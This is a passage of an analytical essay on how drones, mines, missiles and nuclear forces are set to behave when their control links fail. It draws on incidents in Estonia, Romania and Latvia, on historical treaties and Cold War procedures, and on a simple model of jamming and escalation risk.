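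No published evidence shows that these drones had a live link to lose, so they may not be cases of weapons that lost contact and carried on. Long-range attack drones often follow a stored route by satellite and inertial navigation, with no pilot steering them. The causes Herem considers possible are consistent with this. People or equipment may have made errors in setting the routes, or Russian air defences may have pushed the drones off course by electronic interference or physical damage. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said in Tallinn in June that Russia sometimes changes the drones' course to stir up trouble inside the European Union, according to European Pravda's *Зеленський розповів, як Україна може допомогти країнам Балтії* (2026).

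Bad navigation or route data therefore seems a more likely explanation than a lost link. The strays are still good evidence that armed drones which nobody can correct will sometimes cross borders, and that the number grows with the size of the campaign. An operator with a working link and a reliable position could have turned some of them around. But the strays don't show that a conservative default would have helped, because a drone with a false position may not detect a fault, so its default might never start. Most of the 39 drones also left Estonian airspace within minutes. If they had landed or blown themselves up as soon as something went wrong, more might have come down in Estonia.

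The stray drones are mixed evidence about escalation. None of them led to fighting between NATO and either side in the war. Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's assurance that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia, and the wreckage did not contradict it. But Estonia is one of Ukraine's firmest supporters. A government that distrusted the country launching the drones might be less patient, particularly if it had to respond at night to an object it had not identified.

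NATO members have also become more willing to shoot down drones. In May 2026 an allied jet intercepted a drone over Estonia for the first time, and Romania has shot down several since July, according to Myronyshena. These responses are reasonable, but they mean a navigation error can now lead to NATO aircraft firing missiles near the Russian border. They also require many people. Herem estimated that Estonia would need more than 1,000 people serving all year to keep its means of destroying drones ready around the clock in peacetime.

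### Can machines escalate a crisis that people want to contain?

The Baltic incidents involved drones that wandered. A more serious possibility is that weapons follow their settings exactly and start a fight that neither government wanted. RAND, a US research organisation, explored this in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in an imagined crisis, set in a future where artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons were widespread. They could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

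The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also gave their systems more autonomy to signal resolve. The RAND team concluded that widespread autonomy could make crises less stable, and that crewed forces might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

In a crisis, leaders often need time to find out whether a shot was deliberate. If a weapon returns fire on its own, the other side has to respond to a second shot before anyone has explained the first. With a working link, leaders who recognise the mistake can at least order their weapons to hold fire. They lose that option if the link fails and their weapons are set to keep fighting, probably when they are most confused about what is happening.

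Still, the RAND game was a single exploratory game about weapons that did not yet exist. One game can reveal a path to escalation that planners had missed, but it cannot show how likely real governments are to follow it. Players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders. The game also tested autonomy in general and did not compare lost-link defaults. Limited continuation contributes far less to escalation than a default that lets a weapon choose a new target or return fire, so the RAND result is mainly a warning against that broader kind of default.

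### Four boats in the Black Sea

One incident from 2026 did begin with a confirmed lost link. On the afternoon of 4 June, Ukraine lost contact with four Sargan-3000 naval drones near Sevastopol. The explosive boats were heading for the eastern Black Sea and were about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast. Ukraine could not regain control and later told Romania that Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause, according to a Romanian defence ministry statement quoted in Agerpres' *MApN* (2026).

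At 6.20 the next morning, Romanian authorities learned of a floating object beside a berth in Constanța, the country's largest port. It had lodged in a pollution barrier several hundred metres from an oil terminal, according to Romanian media reports cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Navy issues statement on drone incident in Romania* (2026). At 9.54 the Ukrainian navy told the Romanian navy that it had lost four boats and that all of them would soon self-destruct. The Romanians cleared the area, and the boat in the port exploded at 10.27. The other three exploded at sea over the next few hours, and nobody was hurt.

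Each boat was set to destroy itself on a timer. This was a conservative default, or at least a conservative last step, and it worked as designed. But the timer ran regardless of where the boat was, and Ukraine could not cancel the detonation because it had lost the link to the boat. Losing contact prevented people from stopping a safety measure, just as it prevents them from stopping an attack.

The boat's engine was probably running for much of the way to Romania, although Ukraine's navy said it had drifted there. Even if contact failed at noon, the boat covered at least 250 kilometres in little more than 18 hours. That is an average of nearly 14 kilometres an hour, several times faster than a current would normally carry it. *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) notes that the boat also had to travel about three nautical miles inside the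 harbour entrance to reach the berth, along a channel some 240 metres wide and then through a gap of only 18 metres. Nobody has publicly explained what course it was following. It may have been carrying out its movement default using a false position, in which case its movement setting kept it going while its force setting counted down to an explosion.

Romania first responded by asking for a different trigger for self-destruction. In June, Radu Miruță, the interim defence minister, proposed that Ukraine program its naval drones to explode before they entered Romanian territorial waters, according to Dumitrescu's *Interim defense minister asks Ukraine to self-detonate drones approaching Romanian waters*. He put the line at 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast, according to Kyiv Post. By early July he had made the request official. The ministry's version, which Agerpres published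 on 3 July, asks that all naval drones launched into the Black Sea destroy themselves in a safe area outside Romania's zones of interest if they drift towards those zones.

As far as public records show, Ukraine has neither accepted nor refused. It answered 14 questions from Miruță about the accident and called it an isolated case. After Romania asked for a permanent channel between the two navies, they agreed on procedures for warning each other promptly. These procedures may matter as much as the programming, because Ukraine warned Romania at least 15 hours after losing the boats, more than three hours after Romania had found one in its port, and only 33 minutes before the explosion.

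Miruță has argued that the onboard processor could trigger the explosion without a link, according to Chetrari's *Romania Asks Ukraine to Reprogram Naval Drones for Self-Destruction*. That works only if the boat has an accurate position. Interference that cuts the link may also corrupt the satellite position, and a boat that wrongly computes its position as 100 kilometres out to sea will pass the 12-mile line without exploding. A shorter timer would be a useful backup because it needs only a clock. At the speed this boat averaged, a timer set to go off ten hours after contact was lost would have destroyed it well offshore. Ukraine would lose some boats that might have regained contact later, and a boat could still explode close to a merchant ship. Crews of commercial vessels reported two of the explosions on 5 June.

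### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The boats in the Black Sea support an objection to the whole case for stopping. A weapon that stops still has a warhead and has to end up somewhere, which is less dangerous on the open sea than in a town. MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026) reports that a week before the Constanța explosion, a Russian drone crashed into an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people. It was the first time in the war that a drone had hit a densely populated part of a NATO country. Nothing published links that crash to a lost-link default, but an aircraft that cuts its engine over a city would fall in much the same way.

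Weapons that come down without exploding remain dangerous to whoever finds them. On 1 September a resident of Viisoara, a village in eastern Romania, found a damaged drone in a field. Myronyshena reports that specialists from the country's intelligence service found explosives inside and detonated them. It was not clear whose drone it was. A reliable way to disable the fuze would remove most of this risk, though the falling weapon could still hit someone.

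Stopping can raise tensions as well. Within days of the explosion in Constanța, Romania asked its NATO allies to strengthen surveillance and defence on the alliance's eastern flank, according to European Pravda. A commander who expects to lose contact, and whose weapons will then stop, also has a reason to attack early while the link still works. In a crisis, that could shorten the time available for talks, though no published case shows a commander doing this.

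The objection to stopping at once is strongest when the weapon is already over a town or near a neutral port, where continuing to open ground or open water may be much safer. That is a reason to let the weapon keep moving with its warhead locked and end its journey somewhere planners have chosen, but not a reason to let it attack. The only reasons to let it use force are the commander's incentive to strike early and the soldiers who may die if a strike does not happen, and these apply mainly to targets that a person selected before contact was lost.

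## Which default did earlier weapons get, and why?

The timers on the four Ukrainian boats continue an old practice. In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed that drifting mines should become harmless soon after their users lost control of them, and that torpedoes should become harmless after they missed. Designers later built similar limits into scattered land mines and some missiles. Among nuclear forces, American bombers had orders to turn back if they heard nothing, while Britain and the Soviet Union made arrangements to fire after communications went silent.

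### The one-hour rule at sea

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids navies to lay drifting mines unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also forbids them to lay anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings, or to use torpedoes that stay live after missing.

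The hour starts when control ends, which for an ordinary drifting mine is when it enters the water. *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (Bagby, 1925) describes American drifting mines with a valve that sank them an hour after laying. For a boat steered by radio, the hour would start only when the link failed, and the four boats in the Black Sea stayed live for at least 15 hours after that. The convention does not clearly cover them, because it names only contact mines. But Plotnikov argues in *International Law on Naval Mines* (2025) that naval drones may sometimes function as mines, and that some of the same rules could then apply.

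The one-hour limit was a compromise. Mines had damaged a good deal of merchant shipping during and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and the dominant naval powers wanted to ban them, especially drifting ones. Emerging naval powers wanted to keep them, partly to slow down pursuers. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014) explains that the limit gave a fleeing warship time to escape and then protected other shipping. After an hour the mine was of little use to the ship that had dropped it, so navies gave up little by accepting the limit.

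The convention was much weaker on when its rules applied. States whose mines could not yet meet them promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The rules applied in a war only if every country fighting in it had joined. Plotnikov counts 28 ratifications and finds no grounds to think Russia ever joined, so the convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. Many lawyers now think its main principles bind all states as customary law.

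Navies laid about 204,500 mines in the First World War. Bagby, a former mining officer in the US fleet, judged that they generally ignored the rules on loose and drifting mines unless complying suited them. The Dutch authorities had counted 918 mines washed up on their coast by about March 1916, according to *Peril from Drifting Mines* (1917), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*. Of these, 484 were British, 175 German, 58 French and 201 of unknown origin. The count does not show who broke the rules, because an anchored mine that breaks loose is lawful if it becomes harmless when it does. The Dutch, who were neutral, avoided saying how many were live. The newspaper claimed that very few of the German mines were harmless, but New Zealand was at war with Germany.

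Compliance often suited the side that laid the mines, since a loose mine can sink anyone's ship. Russia lost two ships to its own hastily laid mines early in the war with Japan, and Germany later mined the waters around Wilhelmshaven so thoroughly that its fleet could not operate from there. Bagby thought this danger to the user had been a powerful deterrent.

Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concluded that both world wars had shown that the 1907 rules were inadequate. Much earlier, the American admiral Benson (1919) had proposed stricter rules in *Naval Mines*. He recommended that crews lay drifting mines only against a ship in sight that they had recognised as an enemy, and that the one-hour limit should remain. This resembles letting a weapon continue for a limited time and then neutralise itself, although the mine would still have exploded against any other ship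 that touched it within the hour.

Drifting mines became a problem again in 2022. Pedrozo (2024), in *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*, reports that the US and allied navies had found more than 100 mines floating in the Black Sea, and that many anchored mines had apparently stayed live after breaking loose. He blames Russia. Plotnikov is more cautious, because each side accused the other and Ukraine says that Russia seized some Ukrainian mines in 2014. Nobody has established whose mines drifted or whether they had any mechanism to disarm them. A navy can evidently ignore a rule that loose mines must disarm without outsiders being able to prove it.

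Lawyers also disagree on whether a more capable weapon needs to stop at all. The Chatham House summary concludes that mines able to distinguish lawful targets need not become harmless when they break loose. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) is stricter, holding that belligerents must keep some control over their mines or be able to make them safe if they lose it. On the first view, a drone with good enough target recognition could keep seeking targets after its link failed, whereas on the second it would need a way to make itself safe. The first view depends heavily on how well the recognition works, which is difficult for other governments to check.

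### Timers on scattered land mines

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cited here from the UN Mine Action Service's copy, includes failure rates in its rules for weapons used on land. Its strictest rules cover remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter over an area.

Each of these mines needs two mechanisms. The first makes the mine destroy itself, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. The second is a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after a month, but no more than 10 may still work after four months. The other unexploded mines still contain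 explosive, though a footstep should no longer set them off.

Other parts of the protocol are looser. Governments could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. It requires similar mechanisms in scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible", with no required rate. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty, although some European governments have recently withdrawn from it.

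Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand don't need a timer if troops mark, fence and watch the field. If an enemy attack drives those troops away, the protocol excuses them from these duties until they can resume them. The enemy has then caused the loss of control, and the mines have neither guards nor timers. A rule for drones that relied only on human supervision would have the same gap.

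Scattered mines have failed to self-destruct far more often in the field than their makers promised. US forces used about 118,000 in the 1991 Gulf War, set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Officials put the failure rate at 0.01%, which would have left about 12 duds. A contractor who cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported 1,977 duds, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

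The Department of Defense disputed the contractor's count because it included 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, when US forces had fired only 432 of them. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact figure, but excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, or about 1% of all the mines used. Even if no other sector had any duds, that is roughly 100 times the official rate. The real rate could be lower than 1% only if the contractor misidentified many other mines too, or if US forces used many more mines than they recorded, which some of the department's own experts thought possible.

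Later tests found failure rates close to or above the protocol's 10% limit. In 2000 an Army study put the dud rate of that anti-tank mine at over 7% with short-duration fuzes and over 10% with long-duration ones. In a test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed, though GAO lists only one as a dud that could still explode. Sand, snow and hard surfaces also made self-destruction less reliable. When timers are unreliable, commanders have to treat the area as mined even after the deadline. Some US commanders were reluctant to scatter mines where their own troops might later need to pass.

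### Missiles that can call off their own attack

The Aviationist's *Ukraine Receives Storm Shadow Production License from UK* (2026) reports that crews load the mission and target data for Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile, before the aircraft takes off. After launch, nobody can redirect the missile. Near the end of its flight, it climbs, uncovers an infrared camera and compares the camera's view with a stored image of the target. If it cannot find a match and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point planners chose beforehand. The original radar-guided version of the Brimstone anti-tank missile likewise destroys itself if it finds no target in its assigned area.

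Both missiles stop when they fail to recognise a target. A lack of messages does not affect them, since they do not rely on any. Newer versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile have a satellite link that lets operators redirect them in flight, but a missile that receives no message continues to its original target.

With many loitering munitions, a person decides whether to abort. The makers of the Israeli Harop and the American Switchblade advertise that an operator watching the video can break off an attack at a late stage, but this is possible only while the communications link works. Storm Shadow's check is much cruder than an operator's judgement, but an enemy cannot disable it by jamming a radio.

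Anti-radar weapons have had more freedom to search. Israel Aerospace Industries sells the Harpy as a weapon that patrols an area without an operator. The British ALARM missile, now out of service, could climb above a radar that had switched off and hang from a parachute until the radar started transmitting again. These weapons had to wait because a radar crew can hide by switching off. Armed forces could accept the risk because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, but errors still happened. In April 1999, an American-made HARM anti-radar missile fired during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia missed its target and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia. Bulgaria was not at war, and nobody was hurt.

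The US Navy was less comfortable with letting missiles search freely at sea. Its anti-ship version of the Tomahawk could fly more than 400 kilometres and then search for a Soviet warship. The flight took about half an hour, during which a ship sailing at 30 knots could move nearly 28 kilometres and a merchant ship could take its place. The navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s. By then the Soviet fleet was a much smaller threat, so the danger to merchant ships was probably only part of the reason.

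### Bombers that turn back and missiles that may not

In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, adopted a procedure it first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". On warning of an attack, bombers could take off and fly towards the Soviet Union. Each had to turn back at a set point unless it received a coded order to continue.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND who championed the procedure, argued that the alternative would let a single radio failure start a war. Suppose that 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and that each has a 1% chance of missing any message. If they attack unless someone recalls them, the chance that at least one misses the recall is

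1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If bombers return unless they are ordered to continue, missed messages do no harm in a false alarm. In a real war, an average of one bomber in 100 would miss the order and return without attacking.

The calculation assumes that radios fail independently. An enemy who jammed the whole force could make every bomber turn back, so the United States worked to protect the order to attack. From 1961 it kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, and it later built rockets that could broadcast launch orders in flight. The bombers still turned back by default if they received no order, but these measures made that default harder for an enemy to exploit.

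Britain instead relies on letters of last resort for its four missile submarines. Each new prime minister writes one for each submarine, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The reported choices are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the commander decide, or to put the submarine under an ally's command, so the letters are not an automatic order to fire. Before opening the letter, the commander must establish that the British state has gone. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so an enemy cannot know whether a submarine that has lost contact will retaliate.

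The Soviet Union built a technical system for the same problem, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. It could launch command rockets to transmit firing orders to missiles across the country. Some accounts describe it as fully automatic, but Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said people still made the final decision. In his account, leaders first had to activate the system in a crisis. It then checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the General Staff. If it found both, authority passed to a small crew in a protected bunker. Yarynich's direct knowledge makes his version more credible, but outsiders cannot inspect the system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty.

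The United States had a conservative default for a bomber that missed its message but a more permissive one for some of its commanders, so the contrast between these systems is not simply a national one. Declassified records show that President Eisenhower authorised these commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. The Americans did not know that it carried one nuclear torpedo. They dropped small practice charges to signal that it should surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but it apparently never reached the submarine. The crew were out of contact with Moscow, the heat was extreme, and the batteries were nearly flat.

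Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the submarine's political officer, Savitsky decided to surface.

Orlov's account does not go as far as later ones, which often describe a vote in which three officers had to agree and only Arkhipov refused. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. In a talk in 1997, Arkhipov said the danger was greatest after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby. A captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. The veterans also disagreed about whether their orders let them use the torpedo without permission from Moscow.

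In all of these accounts, the lost link was dangerous because the crew had to interpret explosions or gunfire without anyone to explain them. Perimeter required its sensors to detect nuclear explosions as well as silence, and a nuclear explosion is much harder to mistake for something else than a practice charge heard through a hull. An uncrewed vessel that treated silence plus nearby explosions as proof of an attack could have wrongly registered one in B-59's position. Savitsky could change his mind after a conversation or surface to find out more.

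### Why the defaults differ

| Weapon | Default after control or contact ends | Mistake that worried its users most | Could an enemy cause the silence? | Could its users get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting mine | Goes dead within an hour | Sinking a neutral or friendly ship | Irrelevant, since it has no link | No |
| Scattered land mine | Destroys itself on a timer | Killing civilians or friendly troops later | Irrelevant, since it has no link | Rarely |
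| Storm Shadow | Can crash at a preset point if it finds no match | Hitting civilians, where planners judge the risk high | Irrelevant, since it expects no messages | No |
| Harpy | Searches for radars | Leaving air defences intact | Irrelevant, though a radar can switch off | No |
| US bomber on alert | Turns back | Starting a nuclear war by accident | Yes, by jamming | Yes |
| British missile submarine | Checks, then follows the letter | Losing the threat of retaliation | Yes, by destroying the government | Yes, until it fires |
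| Perimeter | Passes authority to a bunker crew | Losing the threat of retaliation | Yes, by destroying the leadership | No, once missiles launch |

The relative harm of each mistake explains much of this, but it also matters who would suffer that harm. Strategic Air Command needed no treaty to make its bombers turn back, because a mistaken attack would have brought retaliation on the United States. Drifting mines mostly endangered merchant crews, and navies followed the 1907 rules mainly when their own ships were also at risk. The drones that strayed into Estonia likewise endangered Estonians more than the Ukrainians who launched them. Armed forces therefore have the least reason to choose conservative defaults when outsiders bear most of the risk, and this is when rules like the one Romania has asked Ukraine to adopt matter most.

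Less is lost by stopping when a weapon can be recovered, since a bomber that turns back by mistake can fly again the next day. But recovery cannot be the deciding factor, because Storm Shadow's designers let it crash without attacking even though it is expensive and cannot be recovered. An FPV drone is far cheaper, so if it does the same, its owners lose much less money, and their main loss is the chance to hit the target.

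The best argument for letting a weapon act after it loses communications is that an enemy can cause the loss. If British submarines had orders to do nothing whenever they lost contact with London, an enemy could disarm them by destroying London. The same reasoning applies less strongly to a drone, because losing a single strike matters far less than losing a nuclear deterrent, and radio silence on a battlefield may have a cause other than enemy action.

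The controlled mine, which the US Army used to defend harbours, is perhaps the closest ancestor of a remotely operated drone. It could not explode until an observer on shore completed an electrical circuit, so friendly ships could sail over it safely. But an enemy could disable it by dragging for the cables and breaking them. Bagby quotes a naval mining expert who warned that these minefields needed guns or patrol boats to protect them.

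## How does enemy jamming change the choice?

Switching on a jammer is much easier than dragging for a minefield's cables, so in war the enemy partly decides whether a weapon loses its link. Jamming achieves less against a drone that attacks even without a link, so the enemy may not bother to jam it. The choice of what a weapon does when it loses its link therefore also affects how often the link is lost.

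A small model of the radar example shows how much this could matter. Its figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an actual weapon, so the model is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions change the answer.

### The radar example in numbers

Suppose the munition sent against the radar can land and fly again. With a working link, a sortie is worth 8 to the attacker on average, in arbitrary units. Jamming cuts the link on 70% of sorties. If the munition then returns, the sortie is worth 1, because the attacker gets the munition back. Limited continuation is worth only 4, because the radar may have moved or the munition may fail to recognise it. Free search is worth 5, because the munition can look for another radar.

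Both ways of attacking without a link can cause an unintended engagement, such as a strike on the neutral neighbour's radar. C is the value lost through one such mistake. Among sorties that lose their link, mistakes happen on 0.5% under limited continuation and 3% under free search. The 30% of sorties that keep their link contribute 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to the average under every default. In the last column of the table, C is 200, so one mistake cancels out the value of 25 sorties with a working link.

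| Default | Value once the link is lost | Average per sortie at C = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1 | 2.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1 |
| Limited continuation | 4 − 0.005C | 2.4 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 |
| Free search | 5 − 0.03C | 2.4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 1.7 |

Free search is worth 5 − 0.03C, limited continuation 4 − 0.005C, and returning 1. The best default is therefore free search when C is below 40, limited continuation when it is between 40 and 600, and returning when it is above 600. C might be under 40 in an empty desert where the most likely mistake is hitting a wrecked lorry. It could be in the thousands if the neutral neighbour might enter the war.

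The 70% does not appear in either equation. If the rate of jamming is fixed, it affects how much the default matters but not which default is best. Heavy jamming therefore doesn't justify free search in this model, although people sometimes argue that it does, because it makes overcautious and overly permissive defaults worse in the same proportion.

### When the enemy decides whether to jam

Now let the enemy choose. Without jamming, terrain and faults break 10% of links, so jamming cuts the link on an extra 60% of sorties. It costs the enemy 3 per sortie in fuel, exposure to attack and interference with its own radios. The munition does 8 units of damage with a link, 4 under limited continuation and none if it returns. By jamming, the enemy avoids this much damage per sortie:

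- against returning, 0.6 × (8 − 0) = 4.8
- against limited continuation, 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 2.4

Jamming therefore pays against munitions that return but not against munitions that continue. An attacker who chooses returning still averages 3.1. An attacker who chooses limited continuation now keeps the link on 90% of sorties and averages

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (4 − 0.005C) = 7.6 − 0.0005C

This is better than 3.1 until C reaches 9,000, up from 600 when the enemy's behaviour was fixed. The boundary between free search and limited continuation stays at 40 because the enemy has no reason to jam either.

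Almost all of the gain comes from munitions that keep their link. In this version of the model, the more permissive default leaves a person in control on 90% of sorties instead of 30%. Unintended engagements from lost links also fall, from 0.35% of all sorties under constant jamming to 0.05%.

That is an attractive result for supporters of continuation, but it holds only within a narrow range of jamming costs.

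| Cost of jamming per sortie | What the enemy jams | Limited continuation is better than returning up to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4, or jammers always on | Everything | C = 600 |
| Between 2.4 and 4.8 | Only munitions that return | C = 9,000 |
| Above 4.8 | Nothing | C = 600 |

The result also assumes that the enemy gains nothing from the attacker's mistakes. The enemy may in fact gain a lot if a stray strike turns a neutral country against the attacker. If one such mistake is worth B to the enemy, jamming munitions under limited continuation brings it 2.4 + 0.003B per sortie, which exceeds the cost of 3 once B is above 200. The enemy then jams, and the limit falls back to 600. A mistake that costs the attacker thousands would probably be worth more than 200 to the enemy, so the figure of 9,000 is least reliable in the cases where it would matter.

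Ukraine says Russia already exploits mistakes in this way. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border, and damaged four empty tanks. Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister resigned within days (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had deliberately diverted the drones using electronic warfare. Höller calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic, although Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia.

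Some European officials wondered instead whether the stray drones were autonomous and had chosen the wrong targets. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Schifrin and Kopelev of PBS News Hour that the two drones investigators had examined were not that type, but she would not give details because they were classified.

### Do jammers in Ukraine respond to what drones do?

Some jamming in Ukraine is a deliberate response to a particular target. In Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare*, a Ukrainian electronic warfare commander with the call sign Monkey describes the routine. A command post detects an object in the air and orders the duty officer to suppress it. Signals intelligence then supplies the frequencies, and the unit picks a suitable jammer. Monkey says that switching on a jammer blindly is not effective.

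Jamming can also bring down friendly drones. Zhluktenko, the Ukrainian drone analyst, told Sandboxx that more than 60 drones may be in the air over a mile of front, so soldiers try to coordinate their flights with their own side's jamming.

Russia's attempts to jam Starlink are the best evidence that jamming follows successful attacks. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, says that Russia first tried it in 2024 near Kharkiv and that Ukrainian forces soon knocked out the equipment. According to UNITED24 Media, Russia did not try again on a large scale until 2026, after Ukrainian mid-range drones had begun hitting its supply lines. Beskrestnov says the new jammer, the Volna Kupol Garant, costs $1.5 million. It covers about 20 square kilometres, a circle 5 kilometres across, so covering 100 kilometres of road would take about 20 jammers, costing $30 million.

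Yet Russia bought these jammers when many of the drones could already finish an attack without a link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's newest drones don't need Starlink* (2026) argues that against such drones the jammer "has nothing left to break", but that probably isn't true of the whole fleet. Reuters' *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that crews still flew most mid-range missions through Starlink in July. One crew commander said their Starlink drones flew without problems as soon as a strike had destroyed a jammer, which suggests that the jammer had been disrupting them.

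Other jammers seem to run regardless of what the drones do. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, earlier estimated that Russia had one large jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, according to the Kyiv Independent. Kyiv has two overlapping networks of jammers, one against satellite navigation and the other against radio control. On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered Russian drones attacked the city and its suburbs and killed nine people. Beskrestnov said that the jamming had left the drones to find targets with their onboard systems, so they struck essentially "anywhere", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

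Ukraine did not switch those jammers off in response to free search. Without them, drones that rely on satellite navigation or a remote pilot could hit the buildings they were aiming at. The attack on Kyiv also shows that C depends on the attacker's judgment. A government that gives little weight to deaths in an enemy city will put C below 40 and choose free search. Predicting that choice with the model does not justify it.

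Jamming near the front has declined for a different reason. Ihor Shuty, a captain commanding a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, says in Dragoman's *The "Waiters" Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out* that jamming from the trenches is dead. Bringing up fresh batteries has become too dangerous, and drones now threaten an area so deep that the larger jammers have moved to the rear. Shuty also says that Russian drones with AI terminal guidance are still rare at ranges of 20 to 30 kilometres, so a change in what those drones do by default when they lose their link can't explain the decline in Ukrainian jamming.

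Jammer operators in Ukraine therefore respond to damage and to their own costs, but there is little evidence that they respond to a particular weapon's default. One reason is that a jammer affects every drone in its area, including reconnaissance drones, so if a single unit lets its munitions continue, the enemy still has all the other drones to jam. A commander choosing for one unit should use the limit of 600. The limit of 9,000 could apply at most to a force that changes the default on nearly all its weapons, against an enemy that can get by with jamming selectively.

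### What the averages hide

At C = 200, limited continuation loses an average of 1 per lost link to unintended engagements. No single sortie has that result, however. On 199 out of 200 nothing goes wrong, and on the other one the attacker loses 200. Over 100 sorties, about 70 lose their link, and the chance of at least one unintended engagement is

1 − 0.995⁷⁰ ≈ 30%

Under free search it is about 88%. An attacker who could absorb several such losses can reasonably go by the average. If a single incident could bring a new country into the war, the attacker should go by the 30% figure instead.

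The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, but Scharre warned that identical munitions can share a flaw. Suppose 500 munitions lose their links during a campaign. If each independently has a 0.5% chance of error, the attacker should expect two or three mistakes and will almost never see ten. A 1-in-200 chance that a shared flaw sends all 500 to the wrong target gives the same average of 2.5 mistakes, but there would be either no mistakes or 500.

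Jamming may expose flaws that ordinary tests miss, so an error rate measured without it could be far too low. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, had five companies test drones and radios in Alaska against simulated jamming. The companies' systems struggled at first to keep track of targets and follow their routes, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025). Jamming caused some of these failures, and immature technology caused others. Several companies improved within the four days, and products used in the war in Ukraine are presumably much better. But for most of the companies this was the first flight outside a laboratory, partly because American firms need official approval for any test that interferes with GPS or communications.

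The enemy can also switch from jamming one signal to jamming another. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that as Russian drones and missiles rely less on an operator, Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation instead. Russia has responded with antennas of up to 20 elements that are harder to jam. Limited continuation could have a higher error rate when the weapon doesn't have an accurate position. At an error rate of p, limited continuation is better than returning only while C is below 3/p. That limit falls from 600 at an error rate of 0.5% to 150 at 2%, so at C = 200 the higher error rate makes returning the best choice.

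Jamming sometimes sends a drone into a third country. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that NATO jets had shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania in September 2026. Ukrainian jamming had apparently pushed it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). The side that jams may then have to explain the incident to a friendly government.

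Decoys and disguises are a particular problem for free search. A dummy radar mostly wastes a munition, but disguise can put civilians in danger. Ukrainian commanders told Reuters that they had hit water tankers full of petrol and painted milk trucks carrying diesel. A person may have intelligence about one particular truck, but a drone searching for military fuel tankers would ignore the disguised ones unless planners added milk trucks to its list of targets. It would then also attack trucks carrying milk, so the enemy's response to free search could raise the 3% error rate considerably.

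### Attacking the jammers

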